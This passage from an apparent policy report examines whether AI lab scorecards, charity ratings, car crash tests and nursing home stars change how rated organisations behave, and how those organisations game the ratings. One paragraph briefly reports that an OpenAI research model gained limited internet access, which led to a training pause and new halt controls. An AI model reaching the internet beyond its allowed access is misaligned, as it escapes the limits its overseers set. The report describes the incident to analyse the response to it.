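Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives clearer evidence that companies respond to scorecards, because it measures disclosure and companies can disclose information in direct response to it.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
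| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who prepared the reports | The index's researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 100, of which 55 were new and nine unchanged |

In 2023 the researchers scored only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports and then published them. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, this change explains much of the rise in scores, because companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For three smaller developers, new disclosures accounted for about half their points. The scorecard clearly caused these companies to reveal more, though some of the new information was as simple as a statement that they used no human labour to create training data.

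The 2025 average fell partly because the researchers made the index harder. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now has to list what it specifically trained the model to do. Fewer companies also took part. Reports that the researchers prepared themselves scored about half as much as companies' own reports, partly because outsiders can't find information a company hasn't published.

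Nine companies were in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Some companies clearly became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. The researchers blame AI's shift from research to commerce. Companies facing copyright lawsuits have reason to hide their training data, and those investing heavily in computing may want to hide the details from competitors. But a company can still choose to be open, as IBM did in the same market when its score rose from 64 to 95.

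IBM's answers also closely follow the format of the sample answers that the researchers sent to companies, which is a very direct sign of the scorecard's influence. For a transparency index, this is mostly good, because the answers are themselves the disclosure. If a lab copied a sample whistleblowing policy as closely, readers would learn much less about how it treats whistleblowers.

Companies also raised their scores by responding to the initial scores that researchers sent them in 2025. They corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average rose by almost ten points. Companies disclosed more about how they protect model weights, among other subjects. Wang and colleagues had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing relevant by the end of 2024, while eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed some security measures. The index's researchers say they prompted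 some of these disclosures. The two counts cover different groups of companies, however, and a new disclosure doesn't show that any lab's security improved.

This influence has limits. Fourteen companies wrote reports in 2024, but only seven of the 23 that the researchers approached did so in 2025. One company that refused said it was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three top scorers all do. The researchers suspect that the largest labs want to avoid the lowest ranks but have little reason to aim for the highest, since Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all finished in the middle. That may be true of those five, but xAI finished joint last with 14 points and didn't write a report.

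### Which advice labs followed

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute told each company in the AI Safety Index how to raise its score. Readers can use the Summer 2026 edition to check what the companies had done a year later.

| Advice | Companies | Result by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic did; Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed parts of theirs or of related systems; xAI did not |
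| Strengthen its draft safety framework | xAI | xAI published a final version in August 2025, but reviewers considered its thresholds effectively non-binding |
| Test models more for dangerous abilities and publish the results | Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek | Meta did more testing; reviewers found large gaps at xAI and little to assess at the other two |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Neither did |
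| Publish a concrete plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | All seven | Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading labs |

Labs mostly followed advice that required publishing or finishing a document they already had. No lab produced the control plan, which is the hardest item and probably the most important. We would see this pattern if the scorecard had a weak influence, but also if it had none, because labs do easy things more often than hard ones anyway.

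Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy is the change most likely to have resulted from a scorecard. In July 2025 the institute asked Anthropic to publish the policy. That autumn Anthropic answered the survey for the first time, shared details of the policy and promised to publish it soon, and it had done so by June 2026. But Anthropic was also under other pressure to publish. California's SB 53 began protecting some whistleblowers in January 2026, and OpenAI had already published its own policy after press reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Any reward from the index was small, since Anthropic's governance grade rose only from B- in Winter 2025, before the policy was public, to B in Summer 2026.

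Meta answered the survey for the first time in 2026, after the institute had recommended that it do so. Its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, which accounts for almost half of its overall gain of 0.22. Reviewers also noticed that Meta was taking the risks of advanced AI more seriously, but said this began when its leadership changed.

The institute treats answering the survey as an achievement in itself. In the press release for the Winter 2025 edition, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five of the eight companies a win for transparency, and Tegmark later said that answering showed the companies cared. Five also answered in Summer 2026, but out of nine companies. Meta had started answering and xAI had stopped. Answering had done little for xAI, which never scored above 1.23, so it may have decided that a slightly worse grade wouldn't matter.

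Labs' marketing could also show whether scorecards influence them. None of the nine companies appears to advertise its grade, but a C+ gives a company little reason to. Mistral publicly disputed the method, which at least suggests that it considered the grade worth answering.

### Withdrawn promises to pause

The most important recent change in labs' policies went against what the Future of Life Institute wanted. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to stop development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary, but now promises only to consider it, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors' models if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its safeguards remain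 stronger than the competitors'.

Reviewers criticised these changes severely, and one thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But the grades hardly reflected this criticism. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Anthropic's new policy was more detailed than most, with definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews, and this apparently outweighed the promise it had dropped. The 2024 edition had a separate indicator for conditional pauses, one of eight in the domain, but later editions did not.

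Grading firm promises might even discourage labs from making them. Suppose a promise to pause earns a lab two points of goodwill, withdrawing it loses five, and the lab sees a 50% chance of having to withdraw it. The lab would expect to lose half a point by promising, so it would do better not to promise. The evidence for this hypothesis is poor. Labs' grades fell little or not at all when they withdrew promises, so any penalty came from reviewers' comments and headlines. A lab that paid attention only to its grade would have learned that it could make a firm promise and drop it later.

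Timing also counts against the hypothesis in OpenAI's case, because its current framework dates from April 2025, when the institute had published only one edition of the index. All four companies also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, though neither of the 2025 editions had an indicator for military use. If grading were the main reason for the retreat, ungraded restrictions like these should have lasted longer.

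Competition is a better-supported explanation, because the new policies make safeguards depend on what competitors do. SB 53 may have contributed too, since its fines give labs a reason to prefer vaguer promises. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued their current policies after the law took effect, but OpenAI issued its policy before the law passed.

The labs may also have changed their minds about whether pausing alone would help, since the world might be no safer if a cautious lab stopped and a less careful one continued. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify. This is consistent with a sincere change of view, but it also suits a company that would rather not stop. A promise to pause is also easy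 to make while the danger is remote. As models approached the thresholds, keeping that promise could have meant giving up a great deal of revenue, which would have tempted labs to withdraw it even if no rating body had existed.

### Laws, lawsuits and incidents

Anthropic now has two safety policies, and comparing them shows how a law can affect what a lab writes. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, from March 2026, defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in financial damage, which closely follows the wording of SB 53. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy has its own definition, aimed at more extreme risks. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, a change that *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* links to the EU's code of practice. No equally specific evidence connects a lab's safety framework to a grade in the AI Safety Index.

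Laws will make the influence of scorecards even harder to measure. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Transparency Index's researchers designed their 2025 indicators to match the official template. If scores on training data rise in the next edition, the law will probably be the main reason. But the researchers also say that policymakers drew on the 2023 index when they wrote the EU's transparency rules. If so, a scorecard could affect even labs that ignore it, by giving lawmakers a list of things to require.

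Lawsuits are a more likely cause of better protection for vulnerable users than scorecards are. When the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI in Winter 2025 to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among its users, families were already suing the company over deaths they blamed on ChatGPT. A jury found Meta liable for $375 million over children's safety, and a company facing such sums is unlikely to respond mainly to a C- for current harms.

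In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before staff used it widely, not afterwards. By November OpenAI required a review before a research model could go to staff. The timing alone is not enough to credit the institute's index with this change. Between those dates, one of OpenAI's research models had gained limited internet access, and the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

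OpenAI described the new rules in "Managing frontier AI risk", published in November 2026. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An incident that stopped the company's most valuable work for eleven days is a much more likely cause of these changes than a scorecard's recommendation. The next edition of the index may well give OpenAI a better grade for the changes, which would then look like a response to the index.

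## How charity raters revised their ratings

Charity Navigator has spent about 15 years revising a rating that rewarded low overhead. At first it based its stars only on finances, so a charity with low overhead and growing revenue could score well even if it had no independent board members. Charity Navigator has since tried to fix this and several other faults, with mixed results.

### Governance scores and joint costs

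In September 2011 Charity Navigator added a score for accountability and transparency. The 17 new measures included whether a charity had independent board members and a conflict-of-interest policy. Kiplinger's *How Your Charity Measures Up* reports that scores changed for half of the nearly 5,500 rated charities, mostly upwards, but that 40% of the 1,200 top-rated charities dropped. Many charities with the best financial scores evidently had gaps in their governance.

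It is less clear that the new score improved governance, since Mayo found that charities tried to earn a fourth star through their finances instead. The governance measures also show only that a policy exists. Charity Navigator takes most of them from boxes that charities tick on their tax returns, and it advises charities that lost credit for missing policies to ask their boards to adopt them.

Before these changes took full effect, some highly rated charities had got into legal trouble. Charity Navigator began issuing donor advisories, which replace a charity's stars while serious allegations are outstanding. The advisories also caused disputes. The Humane Society of the United States lost its rating for at least a year over a $15.7 million settlement, although it had joined the case only by merging with one of the plaintiffs.

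In 2012, Charity Navigator changed its ratings to address reclassification. When a charity mails a letter that both teaches people about its cause and asks for money, accounting rules let it count part of the cost as program spending. Charity Navigator began counting these "joint costs" as fundraising, unless education or advocacy was a large part of the charity's work. Special Olympics International fell from three stars to two. Its defenders argued that the letters included schedules of events and that the athletes needed spectators.

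Charity Navigator told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2015 that only 5% of the charities it rated reported joint costs, and that its policy on them affected fewer than 1% of ratings. It could reverse the allocation of these costs because charities have to disclose it on their tax returns. But when a manager overstates how much of the working week goes to programs, there is no disclosed figure to reverse.

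### The Overhead Myth letter

In 2013 Charity Navigator, GuideStar and the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which checks charities against a set of standards, signed an open letter against what they called the overhead myth. The letter urged donors to consider more than overhead. But Charity Navigator continued to give higher scores to charities with lower administrative and fundraising costs.

Critics were still complaining about this two years later. Charity Navigator replied that it had no plans to stop judging financial efficiency, but that finances now made up only half of the rating and would count for less once it could rate results. Ken Berger, who had just left as its chief executive, compared finance and governance to the two small wheels of a tricycle and results to the big one, but the ratings did not yet cover results.

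The letter doesn't seem to have made donors more tolerant of overhead, since surveys that Qu and Levine Daniel cite show donors' tolerance falling between 2012 and 2018. It might have fallen further without the letter, but the letter was a single appeal, while the star ratings reached donors every day.

### Three-year averages

Charity Navigator revised its financial score in June 2016. Until then, a charity lost points for having any overhead. After the change, it could get full marks for its program ratio by spending 85% of its budget on programs, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *27% of Groups Scored by Charity Navigator Will See Ratings Change* (2016). Charity Navigator also began averaging five of its seven financial measures over three years, so that buying an expensive donor database in a single year would lower a charity's score less.

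Averaging also reduces how much a charity gains from relabeling costs in a single year. Suppose a charity spends $10 million a year, 78% of it on programs. If it relabels $300,000 of office costs as program costs in one year, its ratio rises to 81%. The old method would have used that 81% in the rating, but the three-year average is 79%. To gain the full three points, the charity would have to relabel $900,000 in one year, which an auditor is more likely to notice, or $300,000 in each of three years.

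But the relabeled year stays in the average for three years, so a charity that needs only one more point can now get it with one adjustment and keep it for that long. Averaging also has no effect on a charity that relabels the same amount every year, which is one way to produce the suspiciously identical ratios that Ling and Roberts found.

Mayo's estimates provide no evidence that averaging reduced the adjusting. The response at the four-star cut-off was unusually large both in 2015, before the change, and in 2019, after it. Other parts of the formula also changed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of averaging.

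Elizabeth Searing, who with Jesse Lecy had documented the long fall in reported overhead, served on the task force that advised on the revision. She told Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) that all the changes were improvements. *Reprise*, by the consultancy Public Interest Management Group, was much harsher. It pointed out that all seven financial measures still had equal weight and that four of them rewarded low administrative or fundraising costs.

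Those four measures also overlapped. The shares of spending on programs, administration and fundraising add up to 100%, so moving a dollar from administration to programs could improve two measures at once. The average charity in Lecy and Searing's 2007 data reported spending 81.7% on programs, below the 85% target, so a typical charity still stood to gain by relabeling other costs as program spending.

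Critics had also complained that Charity Navigator penalised charities for not growing. The American Humane Association, for example, had one star for its finances after it closed or merged programs to end years of deficits. Charity Navigator stopped measuring revenue growth in its 2016 revision but kept measuring growth in program spending until 2023.

### The Encompass system

Charity Navigator had planned to start rating results by the end of 2016. It put the project on hold in January of that year, set a new target of July 2017, and introduced impact scores in 2020 as part of a system called Encompass. Encompass scored charities out of 100 in up to four categories, which now cover finance and accountability, impact, leadership, and workplace culture. At first it ran alongside the old star ratings. Devex's *Revamped Charity Navigator scoring will push for more transparency* describes the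 plan to merge the two, which Charity Navigator carried out in late 2022.

Under Encompass, a charity gets full marks for its program ratio once it reaches 70%. Charity Navigator explains that higher program spending doesn't always lead to greater impact, and that it now checks whether a charity's spending resembles that of other nonprofits. In September 2023, it also removed its separate measures of administrative and fundraising spending.

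| Period | Program ratio for full marks | Other overhead and fundraising measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2016 | 100%, in effect | Administrative share, fundraising share, cost of raising a dollar |
| From June 2016 | 85% | The same three, averaged over three years |
| Encompass, early 2023 | 70% | The same three, for larger charities that rely on donors |
| Since September 2023 | 70% | Cost of raising a dollar, for larger charities that rely on donors |

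The ratings still count overhead indirectly after the 2023 revision, although news reports described the revision as removing it. A charity must spend at least 70% on programs to get full marks, so it can spend at most 30% on overhead.

The program ratio's weight depends on how much else Charity Navigator knows about the charity. In the first version of Encompass, the ratio was worth 25 of the 100 points for finance and accountability, according to *Charity Navigator launches new system for rating nonprofit efficiency, effectiveness*, so it made up a quarter of the total for a charity with no other scores. *Improving Your Charity Navigator Rating*, a guide by the accounting firm Wegner CPAs to the system before 2026, puts finance and accountability at 32.5% of a complete rating. At 25 points, the program ratio would be 8.1% of that total.

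Charity Navigator has since changed the points within the category and now combines 45 to 50 metrics in a weighted formula. Its public summaries of the 2026 method don't give the program ratio's current weight, but they make clear that the ratio still counts, since Charity Navigator promises in *The 2026 New Enhanced Encompass Rating System* (2026) that no element of the earlier ratings will disappear.

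The threshold for full marks probably matters more than the ratio's weight in the rating. A charity that spends 80% on programs gains nothing by relabeling another dollar as program spending, whether the ratio is worth 8% of the rating or 25%. Charity Navigator spent 75.3% on programs in its 2025 financial year, which earns full marks now but would have missed the earlier 85% target. A charity at 66% still has a reason to relabel. One just under 50% has a much stronger reason, because Wegner CPAs say that a charity below that level loses the points for every financial measure. Few ordinary charities are near 50%, though, so the rule mainly screens for extreme cases, which is the use of the ratio that Styron defends best.

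*Rating Methodology*, by the Canadian rater Charity Intelligence, uses a range of 5% to 35% for overhead. The lower limit is a useful addition because a charity that reports almost no overhead is either neglecting its administration or miscounting its costs.

The four-star cut-off, where Mayo found the bunching, is a fault that remains after all the revisions. Charity Navigator still sets it at 90, though it has moved the other cut-offs to 75, 60 and 50.

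### A big wheel for 4% of charities

With Encompass, Charity Navigator could collect tax returns automatically, so the number of charities it rated grew from about 9,000 to 242,627. But only 9,784 of them, or about 4%, had a score for impact in Charity Navigator's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Nearly all had one for finance and accountability.

Before 2026, impact counted for half of a complete Charity Navigator rating. When a charity had no impact score, Charity Navigator spread that half over the other categories, so most charities were still rated entirely on finance and governance. After the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii, Charity Navigator recommended 26 four-star charities working on relief. Sixteen had earned their stars on finance and accountability alone, and only four had an impact score, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *With 200,000 Nonprofits Rated, the New Charity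 Navigator Aims High, Falls Short* (2023).

This arrangement gave successful charities a reason not to submit their programs for evaluation. Suppose a charity had four stars based only on a score of 95 for finance and accountability. If it submitted its program and Charity Navigator judged it "cost-effective", the second-highest of three results, it would get 80 for impact. Its total would fall to about 86, and it would drop to three stars. Laura Andes, Charity Navigator's chief program officer, said in 2023 that large charities with four stars seemed reluctant to send data, perhaps for fear of losing their rating.

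The 2026 revision makes the gaps easier to see. A charity's page now carries a marker such as "3 of 4 beacons complete", where each beacon is one of the four categories. Charities that have submitted everything also get a banner and rank higher in search results. This helps donors who look closely, but a charity can still keep four stars while withholding its results.

### Criticism of the impact scores

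For *Charity Navigator's Ratings Are Inherently Flawed. Here's a Simple Solution* (2024), published in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the researchers Maoz Brown and Aaron Horvath interviewed staff at charities with impact scores. A food bank had a top score for its cost per meal, but an officer there said the score would be the same for a hot meal or "just bananas". The score also didn't count the food bank's referrals to housing services. A shelter lost points because its cost per night included the cost of other help for its residents. The director of a charity for poor children abroad said Charity Navigator had judged it only on its American work, which was less than 15% of what it did.

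These examples come from a few anonymous interviews, and charities dislike low scores. But any measure of cost per unit has the fault these examples describe, since a charity can always lower the cost by making the unit worse. Brown and Horvath's remedy was a visible space beside the scores where charities could explain them. They acknowledged that charities with more staff would use it better.

Charity Navigator doesn't seem to have answered the article directly. Andes had already said that it would rather credit a charity with impact by mistake than wrongly mark one down, and Michael Thatcher, its chief executive, had admitted that the more sophisticated parts of the ratings were lagging. The 2026 system comes close to the proposed remedy by showing charities' own success stories beside the numbers, but these stories are more like advertisements than replies to low scores.

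Mayo raises a different worry in The Conversation, that charities will shift towards results that are easy to measure or that help their rating. A charity could also change how it divides its costs. Suppose a food program costs $500,000 and provides 100,000 meals, or $5 a meal. If the charity charges $100,000 of its warehouse costs to a separate nutrition course, the cost falls to $4 a meal for the same food. Charities gained under the old ratings by moving office costs into programs, but under a cost-per-meal score they gain by moving costs out of the program the rater examines. Nobody has shown that charities shift costs this way, and Mayo's data end in 2019, before impact scores existed.

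Before 2026, scores for leadership and culture relied heavily on checklists and questionnaires that charities filled in themselves. Wegner CPAs recommended completing all of them as an easy way to gain points. This casts doubt on Mayo's expectation that leadership and culture will be harder to game.

Charity Navigator used to give charities credit just for answering questions about leadership and feedback. It now scores the quality of their answers, according to its *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026). Charities that use its new impact tool must label each result as a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement, and guesses get much less credit. The tool opened to 500 charities at first and is due to be fully integrated in 2027, so it's too early to know whether charities label their guesses honestly.

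### What funders changed

Charities needed funders to change too, because the pressure didn't come only from raters. In December 2014, US federal grant rules began letting a charity without a negotiated indirect cost rate charge 10% of most of its direct costs to cover indirect costs. State and local governments that pass on federal money must also accept this rate. In October 2024 the government raised it to 15%.

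On $1 million of eligible direct costs, the increase to 15% is worth $50,000 a year to a charity, enough for a part-time finance officer. But 15% of direct costs is 13% of total costs, and it is in the middle of the range that Bridgespan had found too low for most nonprofits it studied. In August 2025, an executive order directed agencies to prefer applicants with lower indirect cost rates when their proposals were otherwise equal. This gives charities the same reason to understate their costs as a low-overhead rating does.

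Some large foundations went further than the government. The Ford Foundation doubled its overhead allowance on project grants to 20% in 2016, and the MacArthur Foundation later adopted 29%. These are substantial changes for the charities they support, but most nonprofits in the Nonprofit Finance Fund's 2025 survey still found it a challenge to raise enough to cover their full costs.

### Whether the reforms worked

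No study appears to have measured whether these reforms led charities to hire more finance staff, buy better systems or report their overhead more honestly. The evidence covers only donors' opinions and charities' scores, and Lecy and Searing's tax data end long before most of the reforms.

Mayo's finding is the most useful for a rater. Donors rewarded charities for gaining stars even when the gain came only from the 2016 change of formula, which suggests that a rater can do more by changing its formula than by asking donors to think differently about overhead.

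Encompass suddenly rated many thousands of charities that had never had stars but had all already filed tax returns. Researchers could compare the overhead these charities reported before and after they were rated with the overhead reported by charities that had been rated for years. They could also check whether charities bunch just above a program ratio of 70%. If charities do bunch there, the lower target has moved the relabeling to a different group of charities instead of ending it.

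### What a lab scorecard could copy

The simplest fix to copy is to stop giving extra credit once a measure reaches a set level. If a rating body ever graded labs on their safety share, that level would work much like a minimum standard.

Averaging would suit figures that a lab can improve by choosing when to measure. For example, a lab would find it much harder to arrange a good safety share for a whole year than for the eight days that Anthropic's figure covers. Averaging would work badly for safeguards, because if a lab weakened the protections on its newest model, users would face the danger at once, and a three-year average would hide most of the change.

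Labels for the quality of evidence would also work well in AI safety scorecards. The Future of Life Institute could show, beside each domain grade in its AI Safety Index, how much of the grade rests on companies' own statements and how much on outside tests or court records. Charity Navigator deletes self-reported data after four years. A lab's answers about testing should probably expire when its next flagship model comes out.

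When a charity lost a star in 2016 because of the new formula, Charity Navigator explained this in a note on the charity's page. It had also emailed every rated charity about a month ahead and left old ratings unchanged. The publisher of a lab scorecard could do all of this. To find out how much of a change came from the method, Charity Navigator only had to run two formulas on the same tax returns, but a lab scorecard's panel of reviewers would have to regrade the old evidence.

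Other revisions relied on charities' tax returns. Charity Navigator could reverse joint-cost allocations because charities report them on a separate line, and it could apply a 70% threshold to hundreds of thousands of charities because they all use the same form, which an executive signs under penalty of perjury. Some labs' parent companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, publish audited accounts, but these don't separate safety from other research and development spending. Until labs report safety spending in common categories, a rating body can't check the share a lab spends on safety the way Charity Navigator checks the share a charity spends on programs.

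Designers of lab scorecards should be wary of copying Charity Navigator's leniency. Andes said Charity Navigator's scale was "tilted in nonprofits' favor" because most nonprofits do some good, and a wrongly low rating could cost a good charity donations it needs. A wrongly high safety grade could reassure regulators and customers about a dangerous model, so raters have less reason to be lenient with labs.

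## How other rating bodies dealt with gaming

Charity Navigator mostly responded to gaming by changing its formula. Raters of cars, nursing homes, universities and countries have also run new tests, replaced self-reported figures with records and, in one case, ended a rating. For cars and nursing homes, researchers can check the ratings against deaths.

### Cars and the untested side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, crash-tests new vehicles and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer quarter of its front, as if it had clipped a tree. The impact misses most of a car's main front structure, so most models did badly at first. Thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by mid-2016, and nearly three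 quarters of these then earned a good rating.

The first sign of trouble came from Ford's 2015 F-150 pickup. IIHS usually tests only the best-selling version of a model, which for the F-150 was the crew cab. Ford had reinforced the front frame of the crew cab but not that of the extended cab, which has smaller rear doors. When people questioned whether the extended cab would do as well, IIHS tested it too. IIHS (2015) rated the crew cab good and the extended cab marginal, and reported that the extended cab's steering column was pushed back nearly eight inches towards the driver. Extended cabs made up 43% of 2013-model pickups, so a large share of buyers might have assumed they had protection that they didn't.

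IIHS had also tested only the driver side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. In 2016 its engineers ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on that side too. The Toyota RAV4 did worst. Its structure intruded up to 13 inches further than in the driver-side test, and its door came open.

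IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) also reports that when engineers removed the bumper covers, the RAV4 and Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, so a visual inspection would have missed that they did much worse on the passenger's side. Their makers had probably used stronger or thicker metal on the driver's side.

None of these manufacturers had cheated. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles sooner, and some of the difference exists because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals also strengthen that side. But a buyer who saw a "good" rating had no way of knowing that it applied only to the driver's seat.

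The engineers also ran an older test, in which 40% of the car's front hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of two vehicles. Both did about as well as on the driver's side. Other organisations run that test in countries where the driver sits on the right, so a company that sells the same model worldwide has reason to strengthen both sides. By contrast, only IIHS ran the small overlap test. A second rating body with a slightly different test can therefore make narrow fixes less worthwhile, even if it doesn't intend to check the first body's work.

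IIHS began rating the passenger's side in October 2017 and required an acceptable or good result for its 2018 top award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) gives the first official results, and Automotive World's *Most pickups need better passenger side protection* gives the 2019 results for pickups.

| Vehicles tested on the passenger's side | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
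|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 small SUVs, 2016 (research only) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 13 midsize cars, 2017 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 pickups, to 2019 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

These are different kinds of vehicle, so the table can't show how much any one model improved. A later round of small SUVs is a fairer comparison. Five of the seven earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the research, thought some manufacturers had reacted as soon as IIHS said in 2016 that it might add the test. Many of the midsize cars had new passenger airbags that looked designed for the test.

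The new test doubled the number of small overlap crashes needed to rate a car fully, and IIHS didn't have time to run them all. So it let manufacturers submit video and data from their own passenger-side crash tests, and said it would repeat some of the tests itself. This reintroduced self-reporting, but IIHS could check the results by buying the car and crashing it.

### The back seat

The next gap in the tests was the back seat. By 2022 every new vehicle earned a good rating in the 40% overlap test, which used a single dummy in the driver's seat. Manufacturers had put advanced seat belts and airbags in the front but often not in the back. In vehicles from 2007 onwards, belted passengers in the rear were 46% more likely to suffer a fatal injury than those in front. IIHS added a second dummy in the back. Its *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) reported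 that all 15 small SUVs in the first group had good ratings on the old test, but only two earned a good rating on the new one, and nine were rated poor.

For 2026, IIHS requires a good rating on this test for either of its awards. Even so, 63 vehicles had qualified by March, up from 48 a year earlier (IIHS, 2026). The winners include the Hyundai Tucson and Honda HR-V, both rated poor in 2022, and the Subaru Forester, which was rated marginal. No minivan qualified, although families buy minivans largely for their back seats.

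IIHS also checks whether its ratings predict real-world crash outcomes. According to IIHS (2025), drivers of vehicles rated good in the driver-side small overlap test are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. For the original side test, they are 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash. Safer drivers may choose safer cars, which could explain part of these differences. Still, if manufacturers had learned only to pass the tests, one would expect no difference.

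IIHS drops or replaces tests that have become too easy. In 2024, it ended its original 40% overlap test. It also stopped rating children's booster seats that year, after most boosters on the market had earned the top rating. A test that everyone passes can't help buyers choose, and the money spent on it could pay for a new test.

### Nursing homes and the payroll

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, rates American nursing homes from one to five stars, partly on staffing. Until April 2018, homes reported their own staffing, and only for the two weeks before an inspection. A home could overstate how many nurses it had, or it could guess when inspectors were coming, bring in extra nurses and report them truthfully.

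Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, in *Five star ratings for sub par service*, found strong evidence that nursing homes in California had inflated the two self-reported parts of their ratings. High scores on those parts could raise a home from three stars, based on inspections, to five stars overall. Homes with more to gain financially reported better figures, but homes with better figures did not do better in inspections that year or the next. According to Brookings, the researchers estimated that 6% to 12% of the homes were probably inflating their figures.

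The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required nursing homes to submit payroll data. CMS began collecting it in 2016 and used it in its star ratings from April 2018. KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* reported that the payroll data showed lower staffing than the old method at seven in ten homes, with an average decrease of 12%. A quarter of homes had no registered nurse at work on at least one day in the last three months of 2017.

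Not all of the 12% was inflation. CMS warned against comparing the two sets of figures because they covered different periods and counted nurses' hours differently. A doctor from the industry's trade group likened the comparison to one between Fahrenheit and Celsius. David Grabowski, a Harvard health economist who helped analyse the payroll data, attributed the gap partly to the move away from self-reports and partly to unusually high staffing around inspections. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) quotes him as saying that the data showed a clear bump, which disappeared after the inspectors left.

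Chen and Dillender (2025) measured this rise in staffing around inspections in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*. On the day of the largest response, nurses at an average nursing home worked 10.2 more hours in total than usual, and nurse assistants worked 6.6 more. Homes also admitted 9% fewer new patients and temporarily discharged 4% more, mostly to hospitals, which left more staff for each remaining resident. The day after the inspection, staffing returned to normal or slightly below.

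The inspection ratings overstated how good nursing homes were, but Chen and Dillender found that the ratings still helped to identify the better ones. They compared patients who lived closer to a home with an above-average inspection rating to those who lived closer to one with a below-average rating. The two groups had a similar risk of dying, judging by their age, illnesses and other characteristics, and people often choose a home nearby. The researchers estimated that a stay in a higher-rated home lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. The ratings were best at identifying better homes among those that changed their staffing least for the inspectors.

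Gaming damages some uses of a grade more than others. If all labs prepare equally hard for a test, their ranking may still be right, and a customer can use it to choose between them. But a regulator can't use the grades to determine whether any of the labs is safe enough.

### What changed after the switch

Many nursing homes kept their stars even when payroll records showed lower staffing, because CMS graded staffing on a curve. In July 2018 CMS therefore began giving one star for staffing to any home that had no registered nurse on seven or more days in a quarter, or that failed to send payroll data CMS could verify. The rule affected 1,387 of 15,616 homes, according to KFF Health News' *1,400 Nursing Homes Get Lower Medicare Ratings Because Of Staffing Concerns*. In April 2019 CMS lowered the limit to four days, and 1,638 homes got one star.

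*Assessing the impact of enforcement and compliance with minimum staffing standards* (Brunt, 2023) compared nursing homes at risk of a downgrade with others before and after CMS introduced the rule. Homes at risk increased their staffing, and more of them met the legal requirement to have a registered nurse on duty every day. Brunt also found that having a registered nurse there daily improved several measures of care. This is some of the best evidence that a rater can improve services by fixing its rating, though the rule reinforced an existing legal requirement.

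The rule applied to the staffing rating, not to the overall rating, which is the one most people look at. KFF Health News' *Short-Staffed Nursing Homes See Drop In Medicare Ratings* reported that in April 2019, 48 of the homes with one star for staffing still had five stars overall, and another 175 had four. CMS had a stricter rule for inspections, which limited a home with a one-star inspection result to two stars overall.

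Homes complained that the new data made them look worse than they were. Payroll systems record hourly work well but can miss a salaried nurse's overtime, and homes had to deduct half an hour for a meal break from every eight-hour shift even if the nurse worked through it. The trade group also calculated that 36% of homes lost stars in April 2019 after all the changes CMS made that month, although their care had not changed overnight. Both complaints have some force, but the payroll errors are fairly small, and missed overtime is unlikely to explain why a home had no recorded nurse for four days.

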